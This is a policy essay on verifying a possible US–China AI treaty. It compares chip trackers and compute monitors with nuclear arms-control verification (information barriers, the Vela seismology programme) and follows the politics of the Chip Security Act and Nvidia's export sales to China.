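Governments have found it easier to accept a simple device used to answer one narrow question. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts developed a detector that could tell the two missiles apart by their neutron emissions, with little disruption to the host's operations.

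The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to show that nuclear material removed from the two countries' weapons programmes would not return to them. Some of the material was still in the shape of weapon parts, and the two governments could not let the agency's inspectors see its form or exact composition. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, in which a detector measured the radiation from a closed container and a computer compared the result with agreed thresholds. Inspectors saw only a green or red light, which showed, for example, whether the container held more than a certain mass of plutonium.

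The barrier's lights revealed very little, which made certification easier but authentication harder. An inspector who sees a green light cannot tell whether the detector is working or always shows green. Inspectors can test the detector with a known sample, but this won't expose a detector designed to recognise the test. The parties developed equipment and a model agreement before the work ended in 2002, but neither government placed any material under the system. Political interest had faded under new leaders, and technical questions such as authentication remained open.

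A chip monitor that reported only that a training run had stayed below the ceiling would raise the same doubt. But its inspectors could test it on ordinary training runs of any size, whereas the agency's inspectors could not bring a secret weapon part to test the detector.

### Buyers who accepted conditions

Other spying equipment besides reconnaissance satellites later helped to verify treaties. In a survey of verification technology, the Stockholm institute SIPRI found that engineers had developed very few of the devices primarily for verification, and that arms control had mostly benefited from work on military intelligence. A chip feature could still be usable for a treaty even if it was first developed to enforce export controls. But a buyer usually accepts an export condition to get a product it cannot make.

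In the late 1980s India bought a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting and accepted American conditions on its use. But depending on an American supplier gave India a reason to seek alternatives, and it also set up a state centre to build its own supercomputers.

Chinese companies have also accepted conditions, although these did not require a monitor in their data centres. A rule that Washington published in January 2026 required third parties in the United States to test H200s before export, and Chinese customers to follow compliance procedures, including screening. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing was less willing than the companies. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to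 enter the mainland, and Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November without publicly explaining why.

This kind of bargain weakens as the buyer's own chips improve. It also gives China no reason to put American conditions on chips that Huawei makes. A treaty would have to offer China something else in return, most obviously equivalent evidence about American computing.

### What would have to change

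An American tracker would have to change in several ways before China could reasonably accept it as evidence under a treaty. The same rules would have to cover chips in both countries, whoever made them. The Chip Security Act excludes chips inside the United States, so a treaty would need a separate American law. An AI agreement could put more monitors in the country with more large data centres, as long as one rule decided where they went. In 1963 the American negotiators likewise expected "some symmetry as well as some asymmetry" between the two countries' seismic stations.

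The two governments might also find a common use for export tracking. Scher and Thiergart consider an arrangement in which the parties to an agreement share a list of restricted countries and an international authority licenses AI chip sales to those countries. China would then help run the system instead of being its target. They think the arrangement would be hard to maintain if a country later decided to break it. Washington would also have to abandon its current policy of restricting China.

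Engineers from both countries would need to study the design and check that the finished devices matched it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could verify chip designs, under strong security to protect the manufacturers' secrets. Chinese specialists have asked for similar checks. After the H20 summons, experts writing in an outlet tied to the regulator called for stronger reviews to find backdoors and firmware flaws in imported chips, according to MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025). Their proposal and People's Daily's call for proof both amount to demands for certification. An open design would not reveal a change made secretly in the factory, which is another reason to prefer simple monitors outside the chip.

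The two governments would have to share control of the signing keys. If every report carried signatures from both an American component and a Chinese one, neither government could forge a report alone. Either could block reports by withholding its signature, but the missing reports would be obvious and could trigger an inspection.

Shared keys would not necessarily prevent one government from shutting down the other's chips. If every chip needed a new licence each month, signed by both governments, either could stop all the chips in both countries by refusing to sign. If the chips ran by default and stopped only on an order that both had signed, neither government could stop them alone, as under MIRI's draft treaty. But a government caught cheating could veto an order against its own chips, so the other would need a different way to respond. The simplest solution would be to leave out the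 off-switch and have the monitor only report. This would answer the Chinese regulator's complaint about remote shutdown more convincingly than a promise not to use the switch.

Some Chinese scientists have supported research on verification. In September 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in signing a statement in Venice, as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It called for work on methods that might one day let states check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. They signed as individuals, and the statement did not commit them to monitors on chips.

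Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic that governments could overcome the practical problems. He argues that, with enough preparation, verifying AI development would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. He recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. A joint trial on a few training runs could be a first step. Relations were unfavorable even for such a trial in mid-November 2026, when China threatened "necessary measures" against the latest American chip rules, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*.

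These changes would also make the tracker much less useful to American export officials, who want to find smuggled chips in China without telling Beijing how and would be unlikely to give Beijing a share of the keys. Washington could keep the export tracker and build the treaty monitor as a separate device. But if the tracker stayed in the chips, Chinese officials would still have the objection they raised over the H20, even if they trusted the monitor.

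## Whether talks or smuggling cases lead governments to act

A treaty monitor separate from the export tracker would need its own political backing and budget. Concern about smuggling has already brought a US chip-tracking bill close to becoming law. The best evidence that diplomacy can have a comparable effect comes from the late 1950s, when talks on a nuclear test ban led the US government to spend heavily on detecting tests.

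### How test-ban talks paid for seismology

From 1946 the United States held that arms control without adequate checks was worthless, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. In spring 1958 President Eisenhower insisted that scientists agree on a monitoring system before any political talks on a test ban, as Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Khrushchev thought technical talks were a way to delay a ban, but accepted them in May.

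The Geneva Conference of Experts, with scientists from eight countries, opened on 1 July. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the small American Rainier test of 1957, but by late August they agreed to recommend a system based on a British proposal for 160 to 170 stations on land. The proposer expected this system to detect and identify 90 per cent of underground events equivalent to an explosion of 5 kilotons or more, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. Diplomats began negotiating the ban itself on 31 October.

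The United States held more underground tests that month, and the results undermined the experts' estimate. In January 1959 the American delegation told the Soviets that the network would be 90 per cent reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. At the State Department's request, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner to find ways to restore the lost performance.

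In its March 1959 report, the Berkner Panel recommended putting 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10, fitting modern instruments at 100 to 200 existing stations around the world, and paying for basic research. It proposed spending about $18 million a year on the improvements, plus $12 million in each of two years on experimental explosions. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support, so the proposed budget was about 26 times as much, even without the explosions. Richards and Zavales write that the government spent about what the panel had recommended for seismology.

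The Defense Department started the programme, later called Vela, on 2 September 1959, 14 months after the Geneva conference opened. In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a major expansion of Vela Uniform, the part that dealt with underground explosions. Bates wrote in *Vela Uniform* (1961) that the expansion was "to support these negotiations". By 1970 the government had spent $202 million on seismology, or about $20 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The programme included a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismograph stations, most outside the United States.

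### Why the talks had this effect

Eisenhower had made verification a condition of the agreement he wanted, so inadequate instruments stood in its way. The experts had described the instruments in enough detail for anyone to measure how far they fell short. When the threshold for reliable verification appeared to have risen from 5 kilotons to 20, Killian could ask a panel what it would take to lower it again.

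Disagreement between the two sides made the need for research more obvious. When their scientists met again in late 1959, they used the same explosions to calculate how strong a seismic signal a test would produce. For an explosion of Y kilotons, the Americans put the magnitude M at

M = 3.65 + log Y

and the Soviets put it at

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A 1-kiloton test would therefore have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, this difference greatly affected how many earthquakes each side expected to produce a stronger signal than such a test. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year, and the Soviets eventually estimated 3,000. Barth notes that the scientists divided along national lines on almost every question, with the Soviets consistently more optimistic about monitoring. If Washington had accepted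 the Soviet figures, it would have had less reason to pay for better instruments.

The Pentagon had its own reason to fund the research, because it wanted to know about Soviet weapons tests with or without a ban. The National Research Council describes Vela's original aim as improving the country's ability to detect and identify foreign nuclear explosions. This interest probably helped Vela outlast the negotiations that prompted it. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, but the Pentagon's research agency still spent $31 million on seismic work in 1970 and between $8 million and $20 million in each of the next 17 years.

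The money came too late to help the treaty it was meant for. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. An American seismologist had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero. In the three decades after the talks failed, six countries conducted more than 1,500 underground tests. States did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, with a monitoring system designed to have 170 seismic stations.

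The United States paid for the Vela program while a nuclear test ban was still only a proposal, which weakens the doubters' argument that governments need a signed obligation before they will fund verification. But diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a specific ban at the time, and experts from both sides had written down how to check it. In their 2026 dialogue, the United States and China have so far promised to exchange views, and they have not published a proposed limit on AI that engineers could use to specify a verification device.

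A present-day counterpart to Vela would be US or Chinese public funding for checking compliance with an AI agreement. The Institute for Progress asked the US government for such funding in August, proposing a verification consortium and federal research programmes. Existing spending could be hard to recognise, because governments may fund useful work for other purposes or keep it secret. For example, the Pentagon's research agency paid for the work on detecting malicious software from a computer's radiation, which Mittelsteadt later proposed adapting for weapons inspections. Such spending could help a future treaty, but it would not be evidence that talks had created the demand.

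### The Chip Security Act and the summits

Most of the Chip Security Act's progress came between periods of US–China diplomacy on AI. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025, almost six months after the Lima statement and 16 months before the two governments opened their next AI dialogue. Eight members of the House introduced a companion bill a week later. The table lists the main events in order.

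| Date | US–China talks | American chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First AI talks, in Geneva | |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | |
| May 2025 | | Sponsors introduce the Chip Security Act |
| July 2025 | | AI Action Plan recommends exploring location verification; H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | | Trump agrees to H200 sales |
| March 2026 | | House committee approves the Chip Security Act |
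| May 2026 | Beijing summit | |
| June 2026 | | Huizenga offers the Act as an amendment to the defence bill |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue in New York; Washington summit | |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting on the 19th | Nvidia's chief executive resigns on the 12th; Commerce tightens chip rules on the 16th |
| December 2026 | | Last congressional leader clears the Act for the defence bill on the 3rd |

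The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. Its supporters cited a congressional report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. They also cited the prosecution that month of three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reported. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, said the bill matched the location checks proposed in Trump's AI Action Plan.

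In November the bill gained momentum from a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia under US criminal investigation for suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export control laws. Infobae reported that Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, said the affair had increased his colleagues' support and that companies would face strong political pressure to verify where their chips were. Huang was out of his post for 11 days and returned with Trump's help.

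On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking software, which had been optional. The company also signalled that it was open to government limits on exports to American adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Pressure over smuggling therefore produced a wider tracking requirement without a new law or a treaty.

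The Act had not become law when Eastland reported on the final negotiations in early December. On the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, had given the last approval needed to include it in the defence bill, but both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign this one with almost anything in it because he wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*.

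### What the sponsors wanted

Nothing in the sponsors' announcements suggests that they had a treaty in mind. Senator Tom Cotton's office gave two purposes for the bill in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025): keeping advanced chips from China and other adversaries, and making them easier to sell elsewhere. Under Cotton's version, the Commerce Department would have made yearly recommendations for three years on how to loosen export controls.

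The House sponsors focused on smuggling. In *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), a press release from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), Huizenga spoke of maintaining America's technological advantage. Moolenaar accused the CCP of using shell companies to obtain chips for its army and surveillance. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said the United States had the technical tools to keep powerful AI "from getting into the wrong hands".

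The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was slightly better suited to supporting a treaty. It required the Commerce Secretary to assess whether chips needed further security features, including for "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate. A compute limit could be such an objective. The assessment also had to cover ways to verify a chip's workload, the provision that Huizenga's 2026 version appears to have dropped. But the text never mentions an agreement with China, and it presents chip security as a way to protect American technology and enforce export law.

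One explicit connection to a treaty came from outside Congress. In a November blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argued that the bill's optional register of exported chips should be mandatory because the records could later help verify a treaty. Rehman also worried about delay. The original bill gave the Secretary 180 days to require the first security features and provided that the Secretary "shall" require any further ones found appropriate. The committee's version allows a year for the first and uses "may" for the rest. Under that wording, even a sponsor who privately hoped for a treaty would have had difficulty getting treaty-grade hardware.

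Politicians use press releases to give the reasons they think will win support. A lawmaker who wanted hardware to verify a treaty with China might well have mentioned only smuggling, so the press releases cannot rule out a private interest in arms control.

### What the dates can't prove

The 2026 summits came too late to have prompted the Chip Security Act's introduction or committee vote, but they could have affected what happened afterwards. Lawmakers might also have acted because they expected Trump to negotiate with Xi and wanted to limit what he could offer, although the bill's sponsors did not give that reason when they introduced it.

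The scandal's effect is also difficult to separate from the other things that helped the bill in its last month. The committee had approved it unanimously in March. It was already in the Senate's defence bill when sponsors of the various chip bills began citing the scandal in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The Democrats had just won control of Congress, and their House leader supported the chip measures.

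The previous year's defence bill offers a rough comparison. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got the Gain AI Act removed from that bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. In 2026 the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills survived the same stage of negotiations. The scandal is one plausible reason, but Nvidia's softer position and the election result are others, and the bills also differed. One case from each year is too few to tell how much each cause contributed.

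The comparison with Vela has a similar weakness. Vela is famous because the talks did produce a research programme, and a fair test would also count arms control talks that produced no new instruments. It may also be too soon to judge the effect of the latest talks. Washington started Vela in 1959, about a year after the end of a seven-week technical conference, whereas the AI dialogue that began in September 2026 was less than three months old when Scott cleared the Chip Security Act. The first AI talks, in May 2024, took place more than two and a half years before that, but they didn't produce a joint text, let alone a specification for a monitoring system.

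### When chip sales become part of the bargain

Talks could also make chip requirements less likely. A president who wants an agreement with China may want to keep the option of selling chips to China, and could resist laws that take that option away.

The clearest sign of such resistance came after Trump agreed to let China buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, according to The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared a post saying the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and added, "Correct." Mast replied that Trump's advisers were free to recommend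 H200 sales but he advised against them, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026.

Sacks's endorsement shows that the White House wanted freedom to decide which chips China could buy, but not that Trump traded the H200 for a Chinese concession. He could also have allowed the sales because the government stood to earn a share of them, or because Nvidia wanted its Chinese customers back. Washington's reasons for letting H20 sales resume and then asking for a share of the proceeds are no clearer. It may have been making a trade concession, seeking revenue or responding to lobbying.

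By November 2026 the administration was tightening its chip controls while the talks continued. The Korea Times reported that the White House had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act against Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, without endorsing the bill. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued its own rule restricting such use, which limited shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The timing suggests that the administration was not planning to relax its chip controls to secure an AI agreement.

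Bessent had described the military understanding reached in Shenzhen as separate from competition in AI. He also said that Trump had taken "a very firm line" on chip sales, The Straits Times reported, and that Trump and Xi did not discuss the spying allegations surrounding Nvidia. China's small orders for the H200 also made chip sales less useful in bargaining, since a government that is keeping most of the chips out gains little from an offer of more.

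Sales limits can also loosen as tracking requirements tighten. Cotton presented tracking as a way to relax export controls, because officials could allow more sales if they knew where the chips went. Washington might therefore offer China or its neighbours more chips if they accepted trackers. Beijing might instead ask for chips without trackers, and the talks would then weaken the hardware requirement directly.

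Congress may soon limit what the president can offer China. The December version of the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. That would make it harder to trade chips away without securing anything on AI safety, but it would also prevent Trump from offering Blackwells if China accepted monitors. Anger over smuggling could therefore speed up export tracking while making a treaty harder to negotiate.

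### Foster's licensing plan

Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act, which would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them switch it off. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online, Infobae reported.

In May 2025, before the Nvidia scandal and the 2026 summits, Foster already wanted chips that would not start without the proper export licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reported this and noted that it would be much harder to build than a location check. The scandal may have improved the idea's prospects. The Democrats' takeover of the House in January should help too, because Foster will then be in the majority.

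Treaty designers could reuse the protected keys and start-up software that a licence check would need, for example to make chips run only at declared sites or within an agreed number of operations. But under an American export law, the US government would presumably decide who received a licence, and foreign owners would depend on its continued approval. In the H20 dispute, Chinese regulators objected to remote shutdown even though nobody had shown that the chip could do it. Foster's bill, if it became law, would require American chips to include something close to remote shutdown.
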